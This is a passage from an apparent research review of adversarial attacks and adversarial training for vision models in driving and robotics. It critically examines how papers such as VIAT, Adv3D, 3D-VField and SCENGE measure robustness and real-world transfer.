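The researchers also built ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark than ImageNet-V, from about 100,000 adversarial renders made by attacking ViT-B/16 with GMVFool. A ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT labels 75.49% of the renders correctly. The best of 40 other ImageNet classifiers, a large transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, labels 29.37% correctly.

This comparison probably includes objects that VIAT trained on. Ruan and colleagues write that ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 objects from IM3D, which has 1,000 objects in total, and VIAT trained on 900 of them. Unless they removed those 900 before scoring VIAT, nine-tenths of the benchmark shows objects that VIAT had trained on and the other 40 classifiers hadn't. VIAT's score of 83.13% on adversarial views of the 100 held-out objects is therefore better evidence that it works on new objects.

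Training on the same objects doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Ruan and colleagues applied VIAT to eight networks, and the results on ImageNet-V+ varied widely.

| Network | Photographs only | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.74% | 31.28% |
| Inception-v3 | 11.33% | 35.68% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.61% | 26.89% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.27% | 33.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.90% | 34.53% |
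| ViT-B/16 | 11.80% | 75.49% |
| DeiT-B | 17.46% | 61.09% |
| Swin-B | 24.00% | 79.25% |

The last three are transformers and the others are convolutional networks, an older design. ResNet-50 got 31.28% here, compared with 59.61% on adversarial views of held-out objects. If the networks could memorise the objects, it should have done better here than on the held-out ones. The 75.49% comes from one of the networks that responded best, so it is a poor guide to what VIAT does for classifiers in general.

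The lead over other classifiers also shrinks when the comparison includes vision-language models, which learn from captioned photographs. Ruan and colleagues tested several without training them on adversarial viewpoints. The largest, a version of BLIP-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 57.92% on ImageNet-V+, about twice the best figure among the 40 classifiers. The same model scored 83.76% on ordinary IM3D renders, so adversarial viewpoints still lowered its accuracy by 26 points. Larger models generally lost less accuracy in these tests.

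### A guarantee for small camera movements

A search can fail to find a bad viewpoint that exists. The longer paper therefore adds ViewRS, a method that certifies that no camera movement below a certain size will change the answer. It builds on randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's answer with an average over many slightly altered inputs. Here the inputs are renders from nearby camera positions:

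$$\hat g(v)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(R(v+\varepsilon))\big]$$

The random shifts $\varepsilon$ have width $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the share of nearby renders that get the most frequent label. If $p_A$ is above one half, the averaged answer stays the same for any camera movement of size up to

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 90% of the renders labelled "sofa", the radius is 0.128. If 97% get that label, it is 0.188. The size of a movement combines all six parameters, each measured as a fraction of half its range. A radius of 0.1 thus allows 18 degrees around the full-circle axis if nothing else changes, and less if the camera moves in other ways too.

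Ruan and colleagues tested models on the IM3D test objects, each seen from one ordinary viewpoint with 1,000 random shifts. VIAT raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 41% to 77% and its average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, or from about 19 to 27 degrees. ViT-B/16's certified accuracy rose from 78% to 94%, and its average radius rose from 0.167 to 0.201. The gains were smallest for Swin-B, whose certified accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

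Each guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the researchers set at one in a thousand per object. The guarantees cover only movements near an ordinary view, so they exclude unusual views such as that of an overturned bus. They also apply only to the averaged classifier, which needs renders from many neighbouring positions to classify an object. A car's camera supplies one image at a time, usually of an object for which nobody has made a NeRF, so ViewRS is more useful for comparing networks than for protecting them in use. Ruan and colleagues did not report how a network trained on random renders compares.

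### Vision-language models

Rendering suitable 3D objects remains a bottleneck, since VIAT needs many pictures of each one. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated adversarial poses from single photographs. They report that the resulting images mislead various vision-language models, that the poses can be reproduced physically, and that they remain misleading against other backgrounds. This shows that even models with very broad training data make such errors, and that finding the errors may not require a 3D model. The results don't establish whether training on the images would remove them.

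Earlier the same year, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, had tried to train vision-language models to handle unusual viewpoints. By their account, VIAT on ResNet-50 takes about 400 GPU hours for 1,000 objects, which they considered too much for large models. They also wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that adversarial training often causes.

The researchers started with CLIP and similar models, which convert an image and a caption into lists of numbers and learn to make the lists match when the caption fits the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the class name whose list is closest to the photograph's. The training data, MVCap, contains 4.6 million images with captions. About half are renders of 24,495 synthetic objects from 100 random viewpoints each, and most of the rest are frames from real videos. Another model wrote the captions. The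 researchers gave it the correct class name each time, because otherwise it also misnamed objects seen from odd angles.

Omniview-Tuning selects outlying views from existing images instead of searching over camera positions. Before each epoch, it converts every image of an object into a vector and calculates a weighted centre of these vectors. It then picks the five images whose vectors are farthest from the centre, and training moves those vectors towards it while also matching images with captions. The model may still label these outliers correctly, so they are not necessarily all adversarial. The method resembles keeping the worst of many random draws. Training updates only small added modules, which hold 6.6 million of the model's 151 million parameters.

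The table shows accuracy before and after this training. OOD-CV-Pose and MIRO contain photographs. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are public counterparts of CLIP, and BLIP is a related model. B/32, B/16 and L/14 are versions of the image network, and L/14 is the largest.

| Model | OOD-CV-Pose | MIRO | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 46.9 → 52.8% | 33.0 → 35.4% | 37.1 → 59.5% |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 48.5 → 56.9% | 34.6 → 42.4% | 44.2 → 61.7% |
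| OpenCLIP L/14 | 52.4 → 57.3% | 42.3 → 50.0% | 53.2 → 69.8% |
| MetaCLIP B/32 | 48.9 → 55.1% | 34.8 → 35.6% | 41.0 → 54.8% |
| MetaCLIP B/16 | 48.9 → 55.2% | 38.5 → 39.2% | 49.6 → 64.8% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 58.9 → 57.0% | 48.1 → 46.4% | 66.4 → 75.4% |
| BLIP B/16 | 50.8 → 55.2% | 27.0 → 31.5% | 36.8 → 54.8% |

Six of the seven models improved on both sets of photographs, by 4 to 8 points on OOD-CV-Pose. MetaCLIP L/14, which had been the best on both, got slightly worse. The gains on ImageNet-V+ are larger, but MVCap draws on IM3D, so this benchmark probably again includes objects from the training data.

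The gains on photographs can't all come from renders, because about half of the images in MVCap are real video frames. Selecting the most unusual views contributed little, adding about one point to a gain of roughly nine for OpenCLIP B/32. The full method raised that model's average accuracy over four viewpoint test sets from 42.8% to 52.6%. When the researchers replaced the five outliers with five random views of the same object, accuracy was 51.5%. When they also replaced the centre with a random view, it was 51.9%. They didn't give separate figures for the photographs in this comparison.

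Teaching the model that different views show the same object contributed more of the gain than the new data did. For OpenCLIP L/14, training on the new images and captions alone raised the viewpoint average from 53.4% to 56.0%. Adding a module raised it to 57.5%, and pulling outlying views towards the centre raised it to 62.3%.

Training caused large losses in accuracy on some datasets, although Ruan and colleagues conclude from averages that the models kept their original performance. OpenCLIP B/32's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, though the training data included ImageNet's own training photographs. OpenCLIP L/14 lost less accuracy, dropping 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on ImageNet-R.

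The researchers then used the retrained CLIP as the image network of LLaVA, a model that describes and answers questions about images. They counted a description as correct if its words were close enough in meaning to the object's class. On ImageNet-V+, the smaller version of LLaVA improved from 32.1% to 41.0% accuracy. On the photographs of OOD-CV-Pose, it improved from 58.7% to 59.1%, and the larger version improved from 60.8% to 61.9%. Under a stricter standard, which required the description to contain the class name, the larger version fell from 48.6% to 48.2% on those photographs.

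## Adversarial vehicles, objects and traffic scenes in driving and robotics

VIAT, the viewpoint training method of Ruan and colleagues, searched over six camera settings, each with a limited range. A car's surface pattern can vary in many more ways. With 1,000 patches that can each be black or white, there are $2^{1000}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{301}$. Training can include adversarial viewpoints from most parts of the camera's range, but only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

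The timing also favours an attacker. Someone who paints a car can wait until a detector is finished, search for a pattern that fools that particular detector, and print it. Suppose the training used one pattern $\phi_0$ and produced the weights $\theta$. The attacker can then reach a loss of

$$\max_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(R(\phi)),\,y\big)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(R(\phi_0)),\,y\big)$$

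Training reduced the loss on the right, which is only a lower bound on the loss on the left. A good score on the old pattern is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle the next one, and a proper test requires a new search against the retrained model. The attacker is limited, though, because a car can carry only one pattern at a time, and that pattern has to work at every distance and angle from which a camera might see it.

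### A car that hides its neighbours

Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, attacked detectors that take images from the cameras around a vehicle and return a 3D box and a confidence score for each nearby object. They looked for a car texture that would make a detector miss everything in view, including the textured car. Some earlier attacks required an object on the roof of the car being hidden, but here the textured car only has to appear in the images.

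The car comes from Lift3D, a generator that produces NeRFs of vehicles. One list of numbers controls a vehicle's shape and another controls its colours. Li and colleagues kept the shape fixed and searched over the colours. At each step, their program picked a random position and rotation on the ground in front of the camera, rendered the car there, and pasted the render onto a street photograph. The photographs came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras. The program then gave the picture to a finished detector and traced the confidence scores back through the render to the colours. With $z$ for the colour numbers, $b$ for the car's pose, $x$ for the photograph, $I$ for the combined picture and $P$ for the confidence in the predicted boxes, the problem is

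$$\min_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log\big(1-P(I(x,b,z))\big)\big]$$

A box with a confidence of 0.6 contributes 0.92 to this loss, and one with 0.4 contributes 0.51, so minimizing the loss lowers confidence. In one of the paper's example pictures, confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.4, which was enough to remove boxes at a display threshold of 0.6. Averaging over poses and photographs makes the texture work in streets the search never used, much as averaging over poses made Athalye and colleagues' turtle work from many sides. The attacker doesn't need labelled photographs, because the search lowers the confidence of every box.

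The researchers tested the texture on 150 held-out nuScenes scenes. One of the detectors they used, BEVDet, combines the camera images into a top-down map of the surroundings. The adversarial car lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.307 to 0.132, but the texture caused only part of that drop.

| Car pasted into the test images | BEVDet's mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Ordinary texture | 0.234 |
| Adversarial texture on the front only | 0.148 |
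| Adversarial texture on the side only | 0.149 |
| Adversarial texture on the rear only | 0.151 |
| Adversarial texture all over | 0.132 |

An ordinary pasted car lowers the score in two ways. It covers real objects, and the detector's box around it counts as a false alarm because the labels don't include the pasted car. These effects account for 0.073 of the drop, about 42%, and the texture accounts for the other 0.102. An attacker doesn't need to repaint the whole car, since a texture on one part causes most of the drop. The attacker doesn't need the detector's weights either. Textures optimised against four other detectors lowered BEVDet's score to between 0.140 and 0.148.

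### Training on one texture

Li and colleagues thought that searching for new textures during training would take too much computation, so they stored many renders of one finished adversarial car and pasted them at random into 30% of the training images. The set of renders is fixed, and it is narrow because they all show the same pattern in varying poses.

| Test images | mAP after ordinary training | mAP after training with the pasted car |
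|---|---|---|
| No pasted car | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| Car with the texture used in training | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| Car with another texture made the same way | not reported | 0.130 |

The training helped against the texture it used. If the detector is BEVDet, it would score about 0.234 with an ordinary pasted car, so the training recovered roughly half of the score lost to the texture. Against another texture made the same way, the retrained detector scored 0.130. There is no score for the original detector under that texture, but if the two textures are about equally harmful, the training gave no protection against the new one. The researchers blame the use of a fixed adversarial car and suggest repeating the search during training in future work.

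Their explanation fits the numbers. A general ability to cope with strange surfaces would have helped with both textures, so the detector seems to have learned this particular pattern. Learning it may even have improved the test score. If the training labels also omitted the pasted car, the detector learned not to report a car with that pattern, and each such car it ignored meant one fewer false alarm in the test.

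The gain on clean images is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues don't name the detector in this experiment. The baseline score under attack, 0.132, matches BEVDet's, but the clean baseline score, 0.248, matches none of the six detectors in their main results, where BEVDet scored 0.307. The two baseline scores may therefore come from different versions of the detector. An improvement of 0.007 over an unidentified baseline is weak evidence for their claim that adversarial training improves clean performance. They also didn't train a control with ordinary pasted cars, and extra cars in the training images might have produced the same improvement.

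### A larger recovery from the same camouflage

In a more recent paper, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They also attacked models that build a top-down map, but they targeted the map itself. They rendered each simulated street with a camouflaged Audi and again without the car, then searched for a camouflage that made the model's two maps as similar as possible.

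Comparing the whole maps hardly worked. The Audi takes up about 3% of the map, and irrelevant differences elsewhere outweighed the relevant ones. BEVFormer-base, the model under attack, had an average precision of 0.618 for the Audi in normal paint and 0.612 with a camouflage made this way. When the researchers compared only the part of the map within 15 metres and 15 degrees of the Audi's position, average precision fell to 0.191. The search took about 20 hours on one GPU.

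For the defence, they made 500 training samples showing the camouflaged car and fine-tuned eight models on them. The table gives average precision for the five detectors. The other three models mark which parts of the map contain vehicles, and are scored by how much the marked area overlaps the true one.

| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
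| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

BEVFormer-base regained 99% of what it had lost, BEVFormer-small 44% and BEVFormer-tiny 26%. But the test camouflage appears to be the same one used in the training samples. Lyu and colleagues say those samples were made with their camouflage, and the only difference from the test set they mention is the camera configuration. The experiment is therefore comparable to the middle row of the *Adv3D* table, where the texture was also familiar, and it includes no test like the one in the bottom row.

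Lift-Splat-Shoot's result also suggests that the models learned to recognize cars by the camouflage pattern, which is an easy cue because it is vivid and always marks a car. After fine-tuning, Lift-Splat-Shoot found the camouflaged Audi more accurately than it had found the normally painted one before fine-tuning. The researchers don't report how the fine-tuned models did on normally painted cars, so we don't know whether fine-tuning made them less accurate on those cars.

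Extra training on simulated images might explain part of the recovery. The models had been trained on real photographs and did badly in the simulator, so before the attack tests the researchers trained them for one epoch on 500 other simulated samples. That raised BEVFormer-base's average precision from 0.309 to 0.618 on the normally painted car and from 0.080 to 0.191 on the camouflaged one. Fine-tuning on 500 samples with the camouflage brought precision on the camouflaged car to 0.615. If that fine-tuning started from the same original model, the other 500 samples are a rough control, and the difference suggests that training on the camouflage helped in a way that more simulated streets did not, though only for one pattern on one model of car.

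The researchers could have run a harder test by evaluating the fine-tuned models on CNCA, one of five earlier camouflages they had compared with their own attack. CNCA had lowered Lift-Splat-Shoot's score from 0.509 to 0.306, and testing on it would have shown whether any of the gain carried over to an unfamiliar pattern. A new search against the fine-tuned models would be stricter still and would take an attacker about 20 more GPU hours.

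### New attacks at every training step

Both experiments used fixed sets because searching for a texture is slow. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, found a faster way to make the images, so they could search again at every training step. Their networks estimate depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows, from a single photograph. A car can use such estimates in place of expensive laser measurements. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on the back of a vehicle to make it seem farther away, so that the car behind brakes too late.

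Depth networks often learn without any measured distances. Training uses two pictures of the same street from slightly different positions. If the predicted depths are right, a program can use them to shift the pixels of one picture and reproduce the other. For two cameras side by side, an object at distance $z$ shifts by

$$d=\frac{fB}{z}$$

pixels, where $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $f$ describes the lens. With $f = 700$ pixels and $B = 0.5$ metres, a car 10 metres away shifts by 35 pixels. If a pattern makes the network place it at 16 metres, the program shifts it by only 22, and the reconstructed picture shows the car in the wrong place. Training adjusts the network to reduce such mismatches.

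Cheng and colleagues treated the back of a vehicle as a flat, life-sized board. They calculated how the board would look from 5 to 10 metres away, at up to 30 degrees to either side, and inserted it into two neighbouring frames of a street video. Projecting a flat picture takes a few matrix multiplications, far less computation than rendering a NeRF. In every training step, they searched for a new pattern that made the current network overestimate the board's distance. They then used the network's mistaken depths to reconstruct the frame, compared the result with the frame before the attack, and updated the network.

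The researchers let the pattern change up to a tenth of the board's pixels to any colour, because someone with a printer can use any colours within a limited area. The usual limit for pixel attacks instead allows a small change to every pixel. For comparison, the researchers trained another network against changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel.

After three epochs of fine-tuning, they attacked each network again. The table shows the average change in estimated distance, in metres, over 100 street scenes for the Monodepth2 network.

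| Attack on the finished network | Original | Trained on large changes to a tenth of the pixels | Trained on small changes to all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to 1/10 of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Any change to 1/3 of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| Changes of up to 0.1 to all pixels | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Changes of up to 0.2 to all pixels | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Patch over the middle tenth | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

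These attacks are new searches against the retrained network, so they test it much better than a familiar texture would. The gain also held when the attacker could change a third of the board, more than three times the area allowed in training. Against strong changes to every pixel, the average error was still 3.46 metres, which is enough to matter in traffic.

Accuracy on unattacked street images fell slightly. Monodepth2's average error rose from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. The error of a second network, DepthHints, rose from 2.02 to 2.12 metres, but its error under attacks on a tenth of the pixels fell from 3.19 to 0.27.

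In their summary, Cheng and colleagues compare their 0.25 metres with 1.18 for a baseline that trains the network to reproduce the original network's depth estimates. That version of the baseline was trained on small changes to all pixels. The version trained on the same kind of attack as their own method is a fairer comparison, and it reached 0.94, which is still clearly worse. They didn't run a control with unaltered boards pasted into the training frames. Such training would probably have helped little, because the network would not have seen any adversarial patterns, but the experiment doesn't show this.

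Using a flat board simplifies the method but also limits it. A real car has sides, curves and reflections, and the training covers only its rear within a narrow range of angles. Training with the board at 5 to 10 metres gave better protection than training at exactly 5 metres or at ranges extending up to 30, even though the test covered 5 to 30 metres. The researchers explain that a distant board covers few pixels, so attacks on it are weak and the network learns little from them. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), an extended version of this work, adjusts for the difference in lighting between the pasted object and the street, and applies the training to other kinds of depth network.

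### Bent cars and crashed cars

Shapes can also change by accident, and here a fixed set has done better. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) trained detectors on lidar data, which are clouds of points made by measuring distances with laser pulses. The detectors use no images, so the experiment needed no renderer. The study is still relevant because it searched for harmful changes to 3D objects, compared them with changes made without a search, and tested the detectors on cars that were not in their training data.

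The researchers filled a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 centimetres apart. To deform a car, their program scales the box to fit it and moves each lidar point according to the nearest arrows. A real lidar can only measure a point along the line of its laser beam, so the program keeps only the part of each arrow that lies along the beam. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the arrow and $\mathbf{u}$ for the beam's direction, the movement is

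$$\mathbf{r}=(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

An arrow 30 centimetres long at 60 degrees to the beam moves a point by 15 centimetres. Averaging over two neighbouring arrows keeps the surface fairly smooth.

A search adjusted the arrows, each limited to 30 centimetres in any direction, until a detector called PointPillars missed cars or misplaced their boxes. Each set had to work on many cars at once, so the search could not exploit the details of a single scan. The researchers made six sets for each of 12 orientations and then kept them fixed. During training, the program deformed one randomly chosen car per scene.

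All the training data came from KITTI, which was recorded in Germany. The test datasets included Waymo, recorded in the United States, where cars have different shapes and sizes from those in Germany, and CrashD, a set of simulated cars that the researchers crashed and then repaired. The table gives average precision in percent. For the control, they applied deformations under the same constraints but did not search for harmful ones.

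| Test data | Standard training | Deformations without a search | Adversarial deformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 77.11 | 76.36 | 77.13 |
| Waymo | 40.86 | 41.62 | 44.61 |
| CrashD, ordinary cars, undamaged | 65.20 | 62.94 | 67.95 |
| CrashD, old and sports cars, damaged | 22.48 | 21.75 | 30.37 |

Training on the adversarial deformations beat the control on every test set, by 3 points on Waymo and almost 9 on damaged old and sports cars, and did not lower the score on KITTI. The set of deformations was fixed, but training on it still helped with new objects, including real ones. The control may have been too weak, however. The arrows start at no more than about a centimetre in each direction, and if the control left them that short, it deformed the cars far less than the search did. Its deformations made PointPillars miss only 10% of the cars, compared with 63% for the adversarial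 ones. Random deformations of the same size as the adversarial ones would have been a stricter comparison.

The strongest attacks did not make the best training data. Without the constraints on how points could move, the search made PointPillars miss 98% of the cars, but training on the results left the Waymo score almost unchanged at 40.95. An earlier attack that deforms each car separately reached nearly 100%, and training on its results lowered the Waymo score slightly, to 40.54. Lehner and colleagues argue that such cars are no longer recognisable, so training on them does little to help a detector find real ones. Raising the limit on how far points could move from 30 to 60 centimetres also made the attack stronger, but training on those deformations lowered accuracy on KITTI by 1.7%. These results support the requirement that adversarial scenes be physically possible, and suggest that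 a search for training data should not simply maximise error.

The arrows also helped two detectors that the search had not attacked. Part-A², the better of the two, improved from 49.76 to 56.08 on Waymo and from 52.33 to 61.34 on damaged old and sports cars. However, a much simpler method helped PointPillars more on Waymo. Rescaling the KITTI cars to the average size of those in the test data raised its score to 49.27 without adversarial training, compared with 44.61 for the deformations alone. Combining the two methods gave 51.32. Rescaling requires knowing the sizes of the cars in the test data.

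The difference from *Adv3D* may arise because nobody designed Waymo's cars or the simulated crashes to fool a particular detector. A fixed set of 72 varied deformations can prepare a detector for these test cars, because it only has to learn that cars come in more shapes than KITTI contains. An attacker would search for a new deformation that the detector handles badly, and Lehner and colleagues do not report such a search against the retrained detectors.

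### Whole traffic scenes

The layout of a traffic scene can be adversarial even if every object in it looks normal. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes SCENGE, a system that builds dangerous situations in the driving simulator CARLA. A language model receives a harmless situation, such as a car turning a corner, along with traffic rules, driving test questions and descriptions of common crash types. It then generates one threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and writes the code to simulate it.

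A second program uses other traffic to make the situation worse. It picks the four of ten background vehicles whose paths matter most to the test vehicle and the threat. It then changes those paths so that the four vehicles crowd the test vehicle and block its view of the threat, with a penalty for jerky movement. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of 40 scenes and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average, which is good evidence that the scenes are physically reasonable.

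Test vehicles crashed in 82% of SCENGE's scenes, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, the best of five existing methods. Liu and colleagues report a crash rate 31.96% higher than the best existing methods, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between SCENGE's rate and the average of the five.

In the retraining experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a driving program on scenes from eight of the ten routes for each type of situation, then tested it on the other two.

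| Scenes used for training | Collision rate on the test routes |
|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 21.0% |
| AdvSim | 21.6% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 17.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 13.5% |
| ChatScene | 4.3% |
| SCENGE | 3.1% |

The collision rate after training was 3.1%, although the text describes this figure as a reduction in collisions. Training on SCENGE's scenes led to clearly fewer collisions than training on scenes from the four older methods, but only slightly fewer than training on ChatScene's. If the test used ten scenes on each of two routes for eight types of situation, there were 160 scenes, and the difference from ChatScene is about two collisions. The comparison shows that some generators make better training scenes than others, but it can't show how much the search adds because it doesn't include a program trained for the same time on ordinary or randomly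 varied traffic.

Whether these results concern vision depends on the driving program's input, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. They built their tests on a public framework, described in *SafeBench* (2022), that offers several input options. In the basic one, the program receives four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, how fast it is turning, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. Another option adds a picture from a front camera. If the program receives only the four numbers, training can only improve how it plans. For example, it may learn to slow down near junctions, which would prevent collisions with pedestrians it can't detect. Without knowing the input, it is safest to treat the 3.1% as a result about planning.

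The same uncertainty affects the test on real data. The researchers selected 140 risky segments from nuScenes, with 2,700 images, and compared the original and retrained programs' paths with the human driver's. The retrained program's path was 21.7% closer. They conclude that the robustness transfers to "real-world perception data", which would be true only if the program processed the images. Closeness to the human driver's path is also an indirect measure of safety, since a program can avoid a pedestrian by a different route. They report no figure for a program retrained on another method's scenes, so the improvement might come from additional training of any kind.

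The SCENGE tests included one system that certainly uses cameras, LMDrive, a driving model that follows written instructions. It scored 87.7 on ordinary routes, 83.7 when SCENGE added a single threat and 80.4 with the background traffic as well. The scenes therefore make driving harder for a camera-based model, but LMDrive was not retrained on them. On a closed road, a real vehicle failed to react in time to a suddenly appearing pedestrian in 11 of 15 trials. Nothing suggests that this vehicle had trained on the scenes either, so the trials support the scenes' realism but don't show whether they are useful as training data for vision.

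### Robots that handle objects

A robot arm also moves according to what its cameras record, so a recognition error can make it drop or crush an object. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide such systems into layers that run from perception through reasoning and planning to action. They argue that errors grow as they pass from one layer to the next. Their early examples include a 2017 attack on the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub. The attack changed only selected regions of the robot's images.

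The survey also notes that many robots now rely on the same few image networks, such as CLIP, so a weakness in one network affects every system built on it. Improvements may not carry over as easily, since the retrained CLIP of Ruan and colleagues barely raised LLaVA's accuracy on real photographs. Similarly, an image network that recognises adversarial objects better may do little for a robot unless the program that chooses its movements also trains on those objects.

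Training that program raises a problem that image classifiers don't have. Warping a mug's handle may make the mug hard to recognise, and it also makes it hard to hold. A robot that gets better at picking up new mugs after practising on warped ones may therefore have learned a firmer grip without seeing any better. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing only the surface pattern, which leaves the grip the same. They would then optimise a new pattern against the retrained robot, count its successful grasps on held-out objects with that pattern, and compare the result with a robot that had practised on random patterns.

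## How transfer to the real world is measured

A robot that gets better at picking up rendered mugs may still drop real ones, and a classifier that recognises more rendered buses may do no better with photographs. Researchers test for transfer in five main ways, ranging from new renders to field trials. Tests nearer the field-trial end are closer to how people will use the system, but each result takes more work, so they cover fewer conditions.

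### Five kinds of test

Tests on new renders give the weakest evidence of real-world transfer, because the training and test images come from the same renderer and the model may have learned its particular materials and lighting. If the objects are held out, a gain does show that the training carries over to new objects. Renders are also easy to produce and come with exact labels, and researchers can search them for the scenes where a retrained model does worst, which is impractical with photographs. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a program that uses realistic renders to find a vision model's errors, and their results show how much accuracy can differ between renders and photographs. ResNet-18 recognised their 3D bowl in 17.5% of renders on a plain white background in easy poses, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. It recognised the baseball in 100% of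 renders and 66% of photographs.

Existing photo collections show many objects, photographed with real cameras in real light, and anyone can repeat the test. However, researchers can't control the conditions in the photos, and they can test only the classes that the collection shares with the training data. The photos usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, such as viewpoint, background and object shape. If accuracy doesn't improve, the training may have failed, or the collection may contain few of the conditions the training was meant to help with.

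Researchers can solve this problem by taking photographs for the purpose, varying one condition and holding the rest constant. The work involved usually limits them to a few objects in one place, which matters because backgrounds can have a large effect. Leclerc and colleagues rendered 16 kinds of object and found that ResNet-18's average accuracy against a grey pier was a fifth of its average accuracy in a factory yard.

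Adversarial textures and shapes don't occur in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to print or build them. Printing changes the colours, and real surfaces bend and shine. Athalye and colleagues showed with a 3D-printed turtle that an attack can survive these changes. To test a defence, researchers have to print a new pattern optimised against the retrained model. Each photograph of a printed pattern also records only one distance, angle and lighting condition, a limitation Yuan and Zhang note in APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural scenes.

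Field trials test the whole system where people will use it, so they can measure what matters most, such as whether a car stops in time. But they usually include few attempts. In the SCENGE trials, a vehicle failed to react to a pedestrian in 11 of 15 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 45% to 92%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Researchers also can't separate the effects of better vision and better planning unless they record what the car's detector found.

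### Oranges under projected light

Most of the training experiments described so far used only renders or existing photographs and recordings. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues took new photographs to test whether training on adversarial lighting helps a classifier under unusual real-world lighting.

One experiment trained three versions of WideResNet, a 16-layer image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The first version trained only on CIFAR-100's photographs. The other two also received 100 renders in every epoch, one version under random lighting and the other under adversarial lighting. The experiment used five networks of each version.

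All the added renders showed oranges. The researchers collected 3D models of oranges from online marketplaces and rendered them against five plain backgrounds, from black through grey to white, because many CIFAR-100 images have plain backgrounds. They placed ten cameras evenly around each orange, all at the same height.

The search began with lighting measured in a real place and followed the gradient in steps of 0.05. It stopped when the network mislabelled the orange or after 30 steps, a limit meant to prevent extreme results such as turning the lights off. The program repeated the search in every epoch, which refreshed the set of adversarial examples. Small changes in the light fooled the network early in training, but later the search needed dramatic changes and sometimes failed within 30 steps. For the control, the program drew new random lighting in every epoch by shifting each coefficient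 by up to 0.5 in either direction.

Each epoch included 100 renders of oranges. Over 150 epochs, a network could train on 15,000 different renders, and the search could make up to 450,000. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of each class, so renders made up one in six of the orange images in each epoch, but well under 1% of all images.

For the test, the researchers projected patterns of light onto real oranges in a laboratory and took 500 photographs with a calibrated camera. The table gives the average accuracy of the five networks.

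| Training data | Laboratory photographs of oranges | CIFAR-100 test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% | about 77% |
| Plus renders under random lighting | 40.4% | about 77% |
| Plus renders under adversarial lighting | 65.8% | about 77% |

Random lighting accounted for 35.8 of the 61.2 points gained, and the search added the other 25.4. Few other experiments have combined real photographs, a control with random renders, several trained networks and a check of clean accuracy. The gain carried over to the photographs even though they differed clearly from the renders. The renderer draws neither shine nor cast shadows, and it lights the orange from all sides, whereas the projector lit the real oranges from a limited range of directions.

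The most serious weakness is the use of a single class, since a network that labeled everything "orange" would score 100% on this test. Every added image had that label, so the networks may have become more likely to label any round object in strange light "orange". The adversarial renders could strengthen this tendency, because they look less like ordinary oranges than the random ones do. The researchers don't report how many other objects the networks mislabeled as oranges. The CIFAR-100 score is a weak check, because 50 new errors of this kind among its 10,000 test photographs would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point, and those photographs weren't taken under projected light. Apples and pears are also CIFAR-100 classes, so photographing them under the same projector would have tested for these errors directly.

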